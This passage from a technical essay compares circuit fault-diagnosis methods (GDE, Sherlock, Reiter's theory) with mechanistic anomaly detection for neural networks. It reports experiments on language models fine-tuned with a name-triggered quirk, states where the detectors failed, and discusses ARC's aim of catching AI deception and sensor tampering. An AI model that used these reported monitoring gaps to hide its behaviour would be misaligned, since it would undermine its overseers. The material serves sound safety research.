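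- unknown (U), which makes no prediction at all.

A candidate now assigns a mode to every component, instead of just labeling it normal or abnormal. A faulty component has to stay in the same mode from one test to the next. Otherwise, its fault counts as unknown.

The example has three inverters in series, A, B and C. The input is 0, so A should output 1, B should output 0 and C should output 1. But the final output is 0. With a weak fault model and equal failure rates, each inverter is equally likely to be the faulty one. Sherlock instead starts with these probabilities.

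| Mode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Stuck at 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Stuck at 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Unknown | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

C usually fails differently from the others because it has to drive an external load. A's most common fault is being stuck at 1, but A should output 1 here anyway, so that fault can't explain the wrong result. If B is stuck at 1, a normal C turns that into 0, which matches the observation. It would also match if C were stuck at 0.

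Sherlock uses Bayes' rule to combine this reasoning with the probabilities. It assumes that components fail independently, so a candidate's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of its modes. It then multiplies the prior by 1 if the candidate predicts the reading and by 0 if the candidate contradicts it. If the candidate does neither, Sherlock treats every possible value as equally likely, which means multiplying by ½ for a digital signal. Finally, it rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

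The prior for C stuck at 0 is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.008, or about 0.0078. The prior for A in the unknown mode is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.00098, which the factor of ½ reduces to 0.00049. The table shows the six leading diagnoses after this test and after a second test, in which the input is 1 and the output is again 0. Inverters not mentioned in a diagnosis are good.

| Diagnosis | Prior | After the first test | After the second test |
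|---|---|---|---|
| C stuck at 0 | 0.0078 | 0.432 | 0.450 |
| B stuck at 1 | 0.0078 | 0.432 | 0.450 |
| A stuck at 0 | 0.00098 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| A unknown | 0.00098 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| B unknown | 0.00098 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| C unknown | 0.00098 | 0.027 | 0.014 |

An output of 0 is correct in the second test and rules out none of the six diagnoses. It still changes their probabilities, because the three stuck faults predicted it and the three unknown ones didn't. Each unknown diagnosis loses about half its probability. The two most probable diagnoses now differ in what they imply about the wire between B and C, so Sherlock, which chooses measurements by their expected information, would measure there next.

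No observation can refute the unknown mode, because it makes no predictions. Observations can only make it less probable. Each digital reading that a rival predicts correctly halves the unknown mode's probability relative to that rival, so ten such readings reduce this relative probability by a factor of about a thousand.

To see why this is useful, suppose the output in the second test had been 1 instead of 0. The output would then have matched the input in both tests, as if one inverter had passed its input through unchanged. Three good inverters can't produce this result. If at least one inverter were stuck and none were in the unknown mode, the final output would be the same in both tests, so that can't explain it either. A program with only the good and stuck modes would therefore have no diagnosis left. Sherlock would have three leading diagnoses, each with a different inverter in the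 unknown mode and a probability of about a third, and measurements between the inverters could locate the fault.

The weak point is the prior probability of 0.001, because somebody has to estimate how often a component fails in ways that nobody has thought of. If we raise it to 0.01 for each inverter and lower the probability of the good mode to compensate, the combined probability of the three unknown diagnoses after the first test rises from about 8% to 47%. According to de Kleer and Williams, Struss objected to both the use of probabilities and the unknown mode. He proposed introducing fault modes only when the reasoning requires them.

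### Diagnoses that stop being diagnoses

With a weak fault model, an abnormal component can do anything, so adding a component to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis. The minimal diagnoses therefore determine all the others. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990) show in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* how a strong fault model breaks this property.

Their example has two inverters in series, I1 and I2. The input is 0 and the output is 1, but the output should be 0. A weak model allows I1 to be faulty, I2 to be faulty, or both. Now suppose inverters can fail in only two ways: the output is stuck at 0, or a short circuit makes it equal to the input. If I2 is faulty and outputs 1, it must be shorted, so it must be receiving a 1 from I1. But a faulty I1 would output 0, whether stuck or shorted, because its input is 0. I1 and I2 therefore can't both be faulty, so {I1, I2} is no longer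 a diagnosis, though {I1} and {I2} are still minimal diagnoses.

The same thing happens in the multiplier-adder device if "abnormal" means that a component's output is wrong on this occasion. {M1} is a minimal diagnosis, but {M1, A2} doesn't fit the observations. With M2 and M3 normal, A2 receives 6 and 6, and its output of 12 is correct, so A2 can't be abnormal.

The reason is that fault models produce a new type of conflict. Every conflict so far has meant that at least one of its components is abnormal, which de Kleer and colleagues call a positive conflict. In the two-inverter example, the fault models also imply that at least one inverter is *normal*, which no positive conflict can express. Minimal diagnoses represent all diagnoses exactly when every minimal conflict is positive.

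De Kleer and colleagues propose replacing minimal diagnoses with *kernel diagnoses*. A kernel diagnosis labels some components as abnormal or normal and leaves the rest unspecified. Every way of labeling the rest gives a diagnosis, but this would no longer hold if any label were removed from the kernel diagnosis. With the weak model, the two inverters have the kernel diagnoses "I1 is abnormal" and "I2 is abnormal". With the fault models, these become "I1 is abnormal and I2 is normal" and "I2 is abnormal and I1 is normal".

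The multiplier-adder device has four kernel diagnoses under the weak model, which are also its minimal diagnoses. Under the stricter description it has six, including "M1 is abnormal, and A2, M2 and M3 are normal", which leaves open whether A1 is normal. The increase is small here, but some systems have exponentially more kernel diagnoses than diagnoses. A subset of the kernel diagnoses may be enough to cover all the diagnoses, but finding a smallest such subset is NP-hard.

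Sherlock's unknown mode restores the simpler situation. If an inverter can also fail in an unknown way, I1 might output 1, so {I1, I2} is a diagnosis again. De Kleer and colleagues point out that the clauses about the unknown mode add no information in pure logic, but they matter because the mode has a small probability. If the builder assumes that the list of faults is complete, the program can prove that a component is sound, but an unforeseen fault can make that proof wrong. With an unknown mode, the program can show only that a fault is improbable, unless it observes directly that the component is normal.

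Behavioural modes also increase computation. If each of n components has k modes, there are kⁿ candidates, so the three inverters have 64 instead of 8. De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock on circuits with up to 400 gates and four modes per gate, which gives up to about 10²⁴¹ candidates. The program keeps only the most probable ones, usually no more than five. It drops any that are less than a hundredth as probable as the best, and can stop once it has covered three quarters of the total probability.

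Kernel diagnoses handle at most two modes per component. Nyberg, in *A Generalization of the GDE Minimal Hitting-Set Algorithm to Handle Behavioral Modes*, replaces them with statements that allow a component several modes, such as "this pressure sensor has a bias or an unknown fault". With five components and four modes each, a single statement covers 256 diagnoses if it restricts two components to two modes each and leaves the other three unrestricted. Nyberg also orders the modes by preference, where no fault is the most preferred and an unknown fault may be the least. This requires less knowledge than exact probabilities.

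### Learning from misbehaviour or from trusted behaviour

Developers who want to catch misbehaviour in a neural network have a similar choice. They can train a classifier on known examples of misbehaviour, which is like using a strong fault model, or they can fit a detector only to trusted behaviour and flag whatever departs from it, which is like using a weak fault model. The classifier may miss misbehaviour that looks different from its examples. The detector doesn't depend on examples of misbehaviour, but it can't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

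The comparison is inexact in one respect, because a weak fault model specifies what a component should do for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. A detector fitted to trusted examples captures only what those examples have in common, so it can mistake a new input for a new behaviour.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has tested both kinds of detector on language models with a deliberately added quirk, which it first published in December 2023. It fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to answer as accurately as possible when the prompt named Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it named Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gave the right answer. A detector had to learn from Alice's easy questions and then pick out Bob's cases among hard questions.

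A simple method reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on this task, but a detector could have succeeded just by checking whether the name was Alice. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a higher anomaly score to a randomly chosen anomalous example than to a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this shortcut harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names from each group. The experiments used Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. The results cover five arithmetic tasks and five others: city populations, the hemispheres of cities, science questions (SciQ), text sentiment,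 and whether one sentence follows from another (NLI).

Some detectors used the network's activations. Others used attribution, an estimate of how much replacing parts of the network's activity with their average values would change the answer. A variant called probe shift estimated how much such replacements would disturb a simple predictor of the model's answers. Most of the detectors then scored each example by its Mahalanobis distance or its local outlier factor. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average of the trusted examples, adjusted for how much they vary in each direction. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its neighbours are.

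The table gives average AUROC for a selection of detectors.

| Detector | What it learned from | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | trusted set | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | trusted set | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | trusted set | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | trusted set | 0.852 | 0.737 |
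| Misconception probe | labelled true and false statements | 0.642 | – |
| Activations, quantum entropy | trusted set and unlabelled test set | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The misconception probe comes closest to a strong fault model. Johnston and colleagues trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, on the theory that Bob's errors might look like misconceptions inside the network. This worked fairly well for populations (0.912) and hemispheres (0.842), but was worse than guessing for addition (0.408). The probe's average covers only six tasks. The local outlier factor on activations averages 0.770 on the same six, so learning from trusted behaviour worked better than using the wrong description of the fault.

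The best detector used a score called quantum entropy. It used the whole test set, without labels, to find directions in which the test examples varied more than the trusted ones. This suits a fault that occurs many times in the same way, as Bob's does, but it wouldn't help developers who need to catch a new behaviour the first time it happens.

### Where the detectors failed

Performance differs widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table compares quantum entropy with the best detector that used only the trusted set. Each score combines results from several layers of the network.

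| Task | Mistral, best trusted-only | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, best trusted-only | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 (no result for squaring) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| NLI | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.975 | 0.741 | 0.789 |
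| SciQ | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |

The scores in the "best trusted-only" columns are optimistic, because picking the best detector for each task requires knowing which test examples are anomalous. Even so, all of the table's Llama scores outside arithmetic are below 0.8. Using a single layer raised the highest of these scores only to 0.809, on Sentiment.

We learn little from some of these failures, because Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for Bob. Johnston and colleagues give two slightly different lists of the affected tasks. SciQ and Hemisphere are on both, and NLI is on one. Leaving out all three raises Llama's average for the local outlier factor on activations from 0.762 to 0.843. The failures on Population and Sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did learn the quirk on both and the detectors still did poorly. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes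 that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

The update also identifies a statistical reason for the difference between the models. Detection worked when the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were far apart compared with the overall variation, and this separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. EleutherAI tried representing the activations with a normalising flow, which transforms them into a simpler distribution, and with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into many features. At best, both performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the original activations.

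Detection might get harder as models improve, since Llama was the more capable of the two models. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by current standards. EleutherAI still found the results discouraging and made this work a lower priority.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the new mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Attribution, which was meant to be the more mechanistic approach because it measures which parts of the network affect the answer, did better in some cases. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. But combining attribution with activations brought no significant improvement on average across tasks.

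EleutherAI also tried the detectors on image classifiers, using pictures an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. Mahalanobis distance on activations scored about 0.8 for a standard classifier but did no better than chance for one robust to such attacks.

The successful detectors may not have recognised Bob's way of answering. In their favour, they did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. The local outlier factor on Mistral's activations scored 0.841 when the answers matched and 0.807 when they differed. The output alone can't explain the score for matching answers, so the detector was picking up something inside the network, but that could have been the type of name. Mistral barely learned the quirk for modular addition, yet the local outlier factor on its activations scored 0.999 there. A detector that recognised Bob-like names would produce this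 result even if the model answered in its usual way.

These experiments don't test ARC's proposal directly, because none of the detectors contains an explanation of the model's behaviour. The detectors mostly apply ordinary anomaly detection to measurements from inside the network. Johnston and colleagues think such methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and more realistic tests.

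### New behaviour that is good

A detector fitted only to trusted behaviour will also flag improvements. ARC describes three ways a diamond can appear safe on camera: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and the AI stops them with a clever defence, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robberies, only the first is normal. ARC thinks its method can probably distinguish the defence from tampering. But the method may also distinguish the defence from an uneventful night, in which case it would flag the defence just as it flags tampering.

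Sherlock has the same limitation. It allows a component to have several good modes, so a valve may be open or closed without being faulty. But it defines the unknown mode as a failure. If a component did something useful that its builders hadn't described, Sherlock would classify it as faulty until someone added another good mode. This is reasonable for a valve, whose designers know what it is for, but much less so for an AI that people have asked to find a defence nobody has thought of.

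Adding examples of known misbehaviour doesn't solve the problem. A classifier trained on past cases of sensor tampering might let the clever defence through because the defence doesn't resemble those cases, but it could let a new kind of tampering through for the same reason.

The quirky-model experiments contain a milder version of this false alarm. Alice's hard questions were new to the detectors but perfectly acceptable, so a good detector had to give them low scores. In SciQ, over 99% of the correct answers to the easy questions were "true", and over 99% of those to the hard questions were "false". This accidental change may explain why the detectors did so badly there. But Population had a similar change, and a detector fitted only to the trusted set still reached 0.987 there on Mistral.

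ARC gives three reasons for pursuing the method anyway. First, the AI's plan can often be superhuman, even too complicated for any person to understand, as long as the link between the diamond and the camera stays normal. Second, a false alarm may be acceptable if the aim is to catch deception, because people can examine the flagged case before the AI continues. ARC acknowledges that this fails when stopping the AI would itself cause a catastrophe, or when people can't judge the case even after it is flagged. For example, halting the AI during a robbery to investigate its clever defence would let the thief escape with the diamond. The third reason, which ARC considers the most important, is that it may be possible to avoid the false alarm altogether by using two sensors to locate the point where their causes meet.

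## Ranking diagnoses and choosing the next measurement

A person examining a flagged case has to decide what to look at first, as does a diagnostician once a program has found the minimal diagnoses. For the multiplier-adder device, the readings F = 10 and G = 12 leave four minimal diagnoses. Logic alone gives no reason to suspect A1 before a pair of faults that cancel out, or to probe X before Z. GDE uses probabilities for both decisions, and Reiter acknowledges that this goes beyond his theory.

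### Priors and updates

GDE starts with the probability that each component fails, which comes from the manufacturer or from experience. Like Sherlock, it treats failures as independent, so a candidate's prior probability is

p(C) = ∏ p(c) for each c in C × ∏ (1 − p(c)) for each c not in C.

A candidate labels each of the device's five parts as working or broken, so there are 32 candidates. The candidate {A1}, for example, means that A1 is broken and the other four parts work. If each part fails independently with probability 0.01, the candidate with no broken parts has a prior of 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. A candidate with one particular fault has a prior of 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096, and one with a particular pair of faults has a prior of about 0.0001. Each additional fault divides a candidate's prior by 99.

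When a reading x = v arrives, GDE updates these probabilities with the rule Sherlock later used. The likelihood is 1 for a candidate that predicted v, 0 for one that predicted another value, and 1/m for one that predicted no value for x, where m is the number of values x could take.

The likelihoods of 0 and 1 come from the device description, so no one has to estimate them. In medicine, someone has to estimate the probability of each test result under each hypothesis. De Kleer and Williams cite a calculation that ten hypotheses and five yes-or-no tests require 2,420 such probabilities.

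The value 1/m is much less well justified, because it assumes that a broken part is equally likely to produce any value. De Kleer and Williams themselves call this estimate suspect and suggest replacing it with 1, which simplifies the computation and, they say, rarely changes the number of measurements needed. Candidates that make no prediction usually contain several faults, so they tend to be improbable anyway.

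### Entropy

To choose a measurement, GDE needs a number that expresses how far it is from knowing the answer. It uses the *entropy* of the candidate probabilities,

H = −∑ p(C) ln p(C).

Finding a candidate with probability p takes a number of steps proportional to ln(1/p), much as a binary search takes more steps when there are more objects. Entropy is the average of ln(1/p) over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. It is highest when the candidates are equally probable and zero when one is certain.

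The *expected entropy* of a measurement is the entropy that would remain after it, averaged over the possible readings:

Hₑ(x) = ∑ p(x = v) H(x = v).

GDE chooses the measurement that minimizes the expected entropy of the candidate diagnoses, because that should require the fewest further measurements. If every candidate predicts a value for the measured quantity, the expected drop in entropy equals the entropy of the reading, so the best measurement is the one whose result is most uncertain.

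Candidates that predict nothing complicate this. Let p(U) be their total probability, and let n be the number of different values that the other candidates predict. The expected change in entropy is

ΔH(x) = ∑ p(x = vₖ) ln p(x = vₖ) + p(U) ln p(U) − n (p(U)/m) ln(p(U)/m),

where the sum covers the n predicted values. GDE reports 1 + ΔH as the *cost* of the measurement. A cost of 1 means that the reading should provide no information, and lower costs are better.

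De Kleer and Williams illustrate the costs with four inverters in series, A, B, C and D. The input is a, the wires between the inverters are b, c and d, and the output is e. When a = 1, e should also be 1. Each inverter fails with probability 0.01, except in the last row.

| What is known | Cost of b | Cost of c | Cost of d | Cost of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
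| a = 1, e = 0 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1 |
| a = 1, e = 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| a = 1, e = 0, A fails with probability 0.025 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 1 |

When only the input is known, GDE measures the output, since a fault in any of the four inverters could show up there. If the output is wrong, it next measures the middle wire, which halves the number of suspects, unless A is more likely to fail than the others, in which case it measures b first. If the output is right, GDE gives every internal measurement very little value, because a fault could be present only if a second fault cancelled it, which is improbable.

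### Two faults that cancel

De Kleer and Williams then work through an example of such a pair in the multiplier-adder device. M2's output is 2 too low, so Y = 4. A2's output is 2 too high, so G = 4 + 6 + 2 = 12, which is the correct value. Only F shows that something is wrong. Every part has a prior failure probability of 0.01, and m is 16.

| Latest reading | Most probable candidates | Costs of the remaining measurements |
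|---|---|---|
| none | nothing broken, 0.951 | F and G 0.88; X, Y and Z 0.95 |
| F = 10 | {A1}, {M1} and {M2}, 0.323 each | G 0.28; X and Y 0.34; Z 0.95 |
| G = 12 | {A1} and {M1}, 0.478 each | X 0.28; Y 0.94; Z 0.97 |
| X = 6 | {A1}, 0.942 | Y 0.90; Z 0.94 |
| Y = 4 | {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}, about 0.49 each | only Z is still informative |
| Z = 6 | {A2, M2}, 0.970 | none left |

At the start, F and G are slightly better measurements than X, Y and Z because each depends on three components instead of one. The reading F = 10 rules out every candidate in which A1, M1 and M2 all work. The three single faults that remain are equally probable.

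{A1} and {M1} predict G = 12, while {M2} predicts G = 10. Measuring X or Y would also separate one of the three diagnoses from the other two, but G is slightly better because it also depends on A2 and M3, so measuring it is more likely to reveal a second fault. The reading is 12, which eliminates {M2} even though M2 is broken, because an error in A2 masks M2's fault.

Measuring X now distinguishes {A1}, which predicts 6, from {M1}, which predicts 4. The reading of 6 raises the probability of {A1} to 0.942. The true pair, {A2, M2}, has a probability below 0.01, equal to that of each of five other pairs.

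De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would have serious consequences. A technician who stopped here would replace a working adder, and F would still be 10. But continuing doesn't look worthwhile, since the two remaining measurements have costs of 0.90 and 0.94. GDE assigns Y = 4 a probability of only about 2%.

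But Y is 4, so M2 must be broken, because 2 × 3 is not 4. This explains F, since 6 + 4 = 10. G is 12 when it should be 4 + 6 = 10, so either A2 or M3 is broken too. Z is 6, which is what M3 should produce, so the broken one is A2. The remaining 3% is the chance that A1, M1 or M3 also has a fault that doesn't show on these inputs.

The probabilities in the table use 1 in place of 1/m as a shortcut. With 1/16, {A1} would reach 0.996 after X = 6, and the true pair would have a probability of about 0.0006. The more careful calculation makes GDE assign a higher probability to the wrong answer, and even a threshold of 0.99 would not have prevented the mistake.

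GDE assumes that parts fail independently and rarely. Under that assumption, most devices with these readings have a broken A1, so its ranking was reasonable. But one internal measurement overturned the ranking, which further study of F and G could not have done because a fault in A1 explains both outputs.

### Why new diagnoses appear

In the same run, when G = 12 eliminates {M2}, the pairs {A2, M2} and {M2, M3} become minimal diagnoses in its place. A program that only crossed diagnoses off its original list would not have added these pairs and would have missed the right answer.

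Reiter proves that this is the only way new diagnoses can arise. Suppose that every current diagnosis predicts either that some statement is true or that it is false, and a measurement shows that it is true. His Theorem 5.7 has three parts:

1. Every diagnosis that predicted the statement is still a diagnosis.
2. Every diagnosis that predicted the opposite is rejected.
3. Any new diagnosis contains one of the rejected diagnoses, plus at least one more component.

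To prove the third part, let Δ be a new diagnosis. Δ is consistent with the earlier readings as well as the new one, so it must contain some earlier minimal diagnosis Δ′. Because Δ is new, Δ′ must be a proper subset of it. If Δ′ had predicted the statement, it would still be a diagnosis after the measurement, and Δ would not be minimal. Δ′ must therefore have predicted the opposite.

If the device is known to be faulty, every new diagnosis has at least two components, so the single faults that remain after a measurement are exactly the ones that predicted its result. Repeatedly halving the list of diagnoses is therefore safe for single faults, but not for multiple faults.

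The number of new diagnoses depends on the reading. Suppose someone measures X when F = 10 and G = 12 are known. If X = 4, only {M1} remains. If X = 6, only {M1} is ruled out, and no new diagnoses appear. Any other value rules out all four diagnoses and produces three new ones: {A1, M1}, {M1, M2, M3} and {A2, M1, M2}.

This is consistent with de Kleer and Williams's point that an eliminated candidate never returns. {A2, M2} was among the 32 candidates from the start, with a very small probability. It was not minimal while {M2} was still possible. A program that tracked all 32 would never have to add a candidate later, but large devices have too many candidates to track, so practical programs keep only some of them.

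Feldman, Provan and van Gemund (2010), in *A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis*, use a program that starts with the diagnoses that have the fewest faults. They note that if the true diagnosis is not among them, measurements can eliminate the whole list. They chose their test cases to avoid this, so their results don't show how often it would happen in practice.

### Independent failures, equal costs and looking one step ahead

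The result in the cancelling-fault example depends heavily on the assumption that components fail independently. Suppose M2 and A2 sit side by side and can overheat together, so that A2 has a 20% chance of failing when M2 does. After X = 6, the probability of {A1} would then be about 0.80 instead of 0.94, and that of {A2, M2} about 0.16 instead of 0.01. GDE's score for measuring Y, where lower is better, would fall from 0.90 to about 0.54, which would be a good reason to keep measuring. De Kleer and Williams say they could extend the method to dependent faults, but that doing so would require a great deal of data.

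They also assume that a measurement doesn't disturb the device and that a component's behaviour doesn't change over time, which excludes faults that come and go.

Assuming that every measurement takes the same effort is convenient but not very realistic. Suppose exactly one of the four inverters is broken, each with the same probability, and the output is wrong. Reading b or d takes one minute, but reading c takes ten because someone has to remove a cover. Starting with c, as GDE would, always takes 11 minutes, because one more reading then identifies the broken inverter. Reading b, then d, then c, and stopping once the broken inverter is identified, takes 6.75 minutes on average. Some later methods therefore consider the effort each measurement takes as well as the number of measurements.

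GDE also considers only one measurement at a time. A full plan would specify what to measure after every possible result. In *Application of heuristic search and information theory to sequential fault diagnosis*, Pattipati and Alexandridis treat finding the best plan as constructing an optimal decision tree, which is known to be NP-complete. In his slides on *Myopic Strategies*, de Kleer calls optimal probing computationally unusable and says that looking one step ahead is often close to optimal.

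Some evidence suggests that looking one measurement ahead is often enough. Feldman and colleagues report that one-step lookahead minimizes the average number of tests under certain conditions, including equal test costs and equal failure probabilities. They also cite earlier work that found little benefit in planning several probes together. In *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction*, Siddiqi and Huang (2011) cite experiments on single faults in the ISCAS85 circuits, where the entropy method came close to the best possible plan. None of these results covers multiple faults with unequal test costs.

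### Later methods and what they save

GDE's entropy calculation needs a set of diagnoses, and large circuits can have too many to list. Siddiqi and Huang avoid listing them by compiling the circuit into a logical form from which a program can quickly calculate the probability that any gate is broken or that any wire carries a 1. Their method picks the gate most likely to be broken and measures whichever of its wires has the most uncertain value.

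The table shows the average number of measurements needed to find a single fault. The random strategy measures wires in an arbitrary order until the fault is certain.

| Circuit | Gates | Random order | Most uncertain wire | Most suspect gate, then its most uncertain wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 160 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 6.7 |
| c499 | 202 | 109.6 | 58.1 | 6.5 |
| c880 | 383 | 221.0 | 26.8 | 10.8 |
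| c1355 | 546 | 327.2 | 82.6 | 34.1 |

The advantage remains with more faults. With five in c432, the averages are 117.8, 68.4 and 9.4. Random order is a very weak baseline because no technician works that way, so comparing the last two columns is more useful.

Siddiqi and Huang attribute the poor results of measuring the most uncertain wire to the huge number of far-fetched diagnoses, which distort each wire's uncertainty. When they discarded diagnoses with more faults than the circuit had, this strategy needed only 3.7 measurements on c432. In practice, though, a diagnostician doesn't know the number of faults in advance.

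Siddiqi and Huang could compare their method with GDE only on circuit fragments of 13 to 17 gates, because the teaching version of GDE they had could not solve any of the full circuits. The two methods needed similar numbers of measurements. Their program took about 0.01 seconds per case, while GDE's average time reached 4,103 seconds for double faults in the 17-gate fragments.

For larger circuits, the program treats a self-contained group of gates as one component and examines its contents only if it proves faulty. This cut the average for single faults in c1355 from 34.1 measurements to 9.3, but raised the average for c432 from 6.7 to 15.4, because the program sometimes had to work through several levels to find a fault it could have reached directly. After a further simplification, it solved all 300 cases for c5315, which has 2,307 gates, with an average of 7.2 measurements for single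 faults and 24.4 for five faults. It never solved c6288, whose flat structure has few such groups.

Feldman and colleagues assume that all faults are equally probable and rare. Entropy then depends only on how many of the smallest diagnoses remain, so their program chooses the measurement expected to leave the fewest. In one of their examples, measuring one wire would split five diagnoses three and two, leaving (3² + 2²)/5 = 2.6 on average. Measuring another would split them four and one, leaving 3.4, so the program chooses the first wire.

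On most of the benchmark circuits, each probe eliminated about half of the remaining diagnoses. The test cases for c5315 began with 6,202 double faults on average, so at that rate about 13 probes would narrow them to one. In c432, the fraction left after each probe varied much more from case to case, between 0.1 and 0.82.

A diagnostician who can't reach the internal wires can change the inputs and watch the outputs. Feldman and colleagues let their program control a quarter of the inputs, choosing greedily. The number of diagnoses again fell geometrically, though not necessarily to one. The average fraction left after each step ranged from 0.34 to 0.71, depending on the circuit. This took much more computing than probing, up to about 40 minutes per case.

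*Efficient Sequential Model-Based Fault-Localization with Partial Diagnoses* speeds up the choice of the next measurement by working with incomplete diagnoses. In *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis*, Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues choose software tests greedily, so that a programmer can locate several bugs with few tests.

### What ε has in common with a prior

ARC's detection rule has no failure probabilities. Its nearest equivalent is ε, which in the idealised case is an upper bound on the chance that a bad mechanism produced a randomly chosen trusted example of the behaviour. It is similar to a prior, but it covers all the bad mechanisms together, so it can't be used to rank them. It also stays fixed, whereas GDE updates its probabilities after every measurement.

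Rarity has opposite effects in the two methods. GDE ranks a rare fault low because it is an unlikely explanation, while ARC's rule flags a mechanism because it rarely operated on the trusted set. The effects differ because GDE's prior measures how often something goes wrong. A mechanism's share on the trusted set measures how often it operated when the results were acceptable, so a large share is evidence in its favour.

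For the same reason, we can't use ε to judge how likely a flagged input is to be bad. Suppose a detector catches every bad input and also flags one in a thousand harmless ones. If one input in 100,000 is bad, only about 1% of the flagged inputs are bad. If one in a hundred is bad, about 91% are. We need the rate of bad behaviour on new inputs to distinguish these cases, and ε only limits the rate on trusted ones.

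The assumption that faults are independent is also hard to justify for a network. In a circuit, two faults cancel at an output only by coincidence, which is why GDE gave {A2, M2} such a low probability. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to make the outputs look right, so it can favour internal errors that cancel there. A correct output is therefore weaker evidence of correct internal behaviour in a network than in a circuit.

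### Choosing what to interpret

Researchers can easily record all of a neural network's activations, but they have no design that specifies what the values should be. A technician with a probe has such a design, but each reading takes effort.

GDE's formula shows why having readings that are easy to take doesn't solve the problem. If no hypothesis predicts a value for an activation, every candidate belongs to U. Then p(U) = 1 and n = 0, so ΔH = 0 and the cost is exactly 1. By this measure, reading the activation provides no information about which hypothesis is true.

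De Kleer and Williams describe a small version of this problem. Suppose the model of an inverter can calculate the output from the input but not the input from the output. If someone measures the output as 1, GDE doesn't infer that the input should be 0. It therefore has no predicted value to test at the input and doesn't consider measuring there, even though the wire is accessible.

The limiting factor for a network is therefore interpretation, the work of finding out what an activation represents and what each hypothesis implies about it. In principle, expected entropy could guide that work too. In ARC's Game of Life problem, an entropy calculation would immediately select the midpoint between the sensors at step 100 for inspection, because the one-glider hypothesis predicts a glider there. But the calculation can't do the hard part, which is identifying the activations that represent the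 midpoint.

Some existing detectors already offer a rough guide to what to inspect after a flag. Researchers could use the attribution methods from EleutherAI's experiments to start with the parts of the network that most affected the answer, or they could score each layer separately and start where the activations are most unusual. Neither order follows GDE's criterion. A part can strongly affect every answer, including normal ones, and unusual activations may only reflect an unusual input. EleutherAI's experiments tested whether these scores could detect anomalous inputs, but did not test whether they help researchers find the cause.

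ARC's rule would be a better starting point if anyone could implement it. A flag means that some plausibly good sub-explanation has failed. An investigator would first inspect the mechanisms missing from it, just as a technician would first test the components in a minimal diagnosis. If several such sub-explanations fail, the investigator could look for a mechanism missing from some but not others, and check whether it contributed to the output.

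## Diagnosis when the sensors may be wrong

In every diagnosis so far, we have assumed that the readings are correct. When the output F read 10, we took its actual value to be 10, so the fault had to lie in a multiplier or an adder. But readings come from sensors, which can also break. Reiter's theory can handle this without being extended, because a sensor can be treated as another component with its own abnormality assumption.

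### Sensors as components

Suppose the multiplier-adder device has a sensor SF on output F and a sensor SG on output G. The observation now records what the sensors display, and the system description gains a sentence about how they work:

SENSOR(s) ∧ ¬AB(s) → reading(s) = value(s)

A sensor that is not abnormal displays the true value of the quantity it measures, but an abnormal sensor may display anything, including the true value.

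SF displays 10 and SG displays 12. The two earlier minimal conflicts now also include sensors. The first comes from comparing a prediction with the reading at F, so it becomes {A1, M1, M2, SF}. The second comes from using the reading at F to predict the one at G, so it becomes {A1, A2, M1, M3, SF, SG}. These two conflicts have six minimal hitting sets.

| Minimal diagnosis | True F | True G | What would have happened |
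|---|---|---|---|
| {A1} | 10 | 12 | A1 added 6 and 6 incorrectly |
| {M1} | 10 | 12 | M1 put out 4 |
| {SF} | 12 | 12 | SF displayed 10 instead of 12 |
| {M2, A2} | 10 | 12 | M2 put out 4, and A2 added 2 too many |
| {M2, M3} | 10 | 12 | M2 put out 4, and M3 put out 8 |
| {M2, SG} | 10 | 10 | M2 put out 4, and SG displayed 12 instead of 10 |

The four original diagnoses remain because trusting the readings is the same as assuming that both sensors are normal. The two new ones drop that assumption. The reading of 12 at G was the only evidence against a fault in M2 alone, so {M2, SG} becomes a diagnosis once the sensor at G can be faulty.

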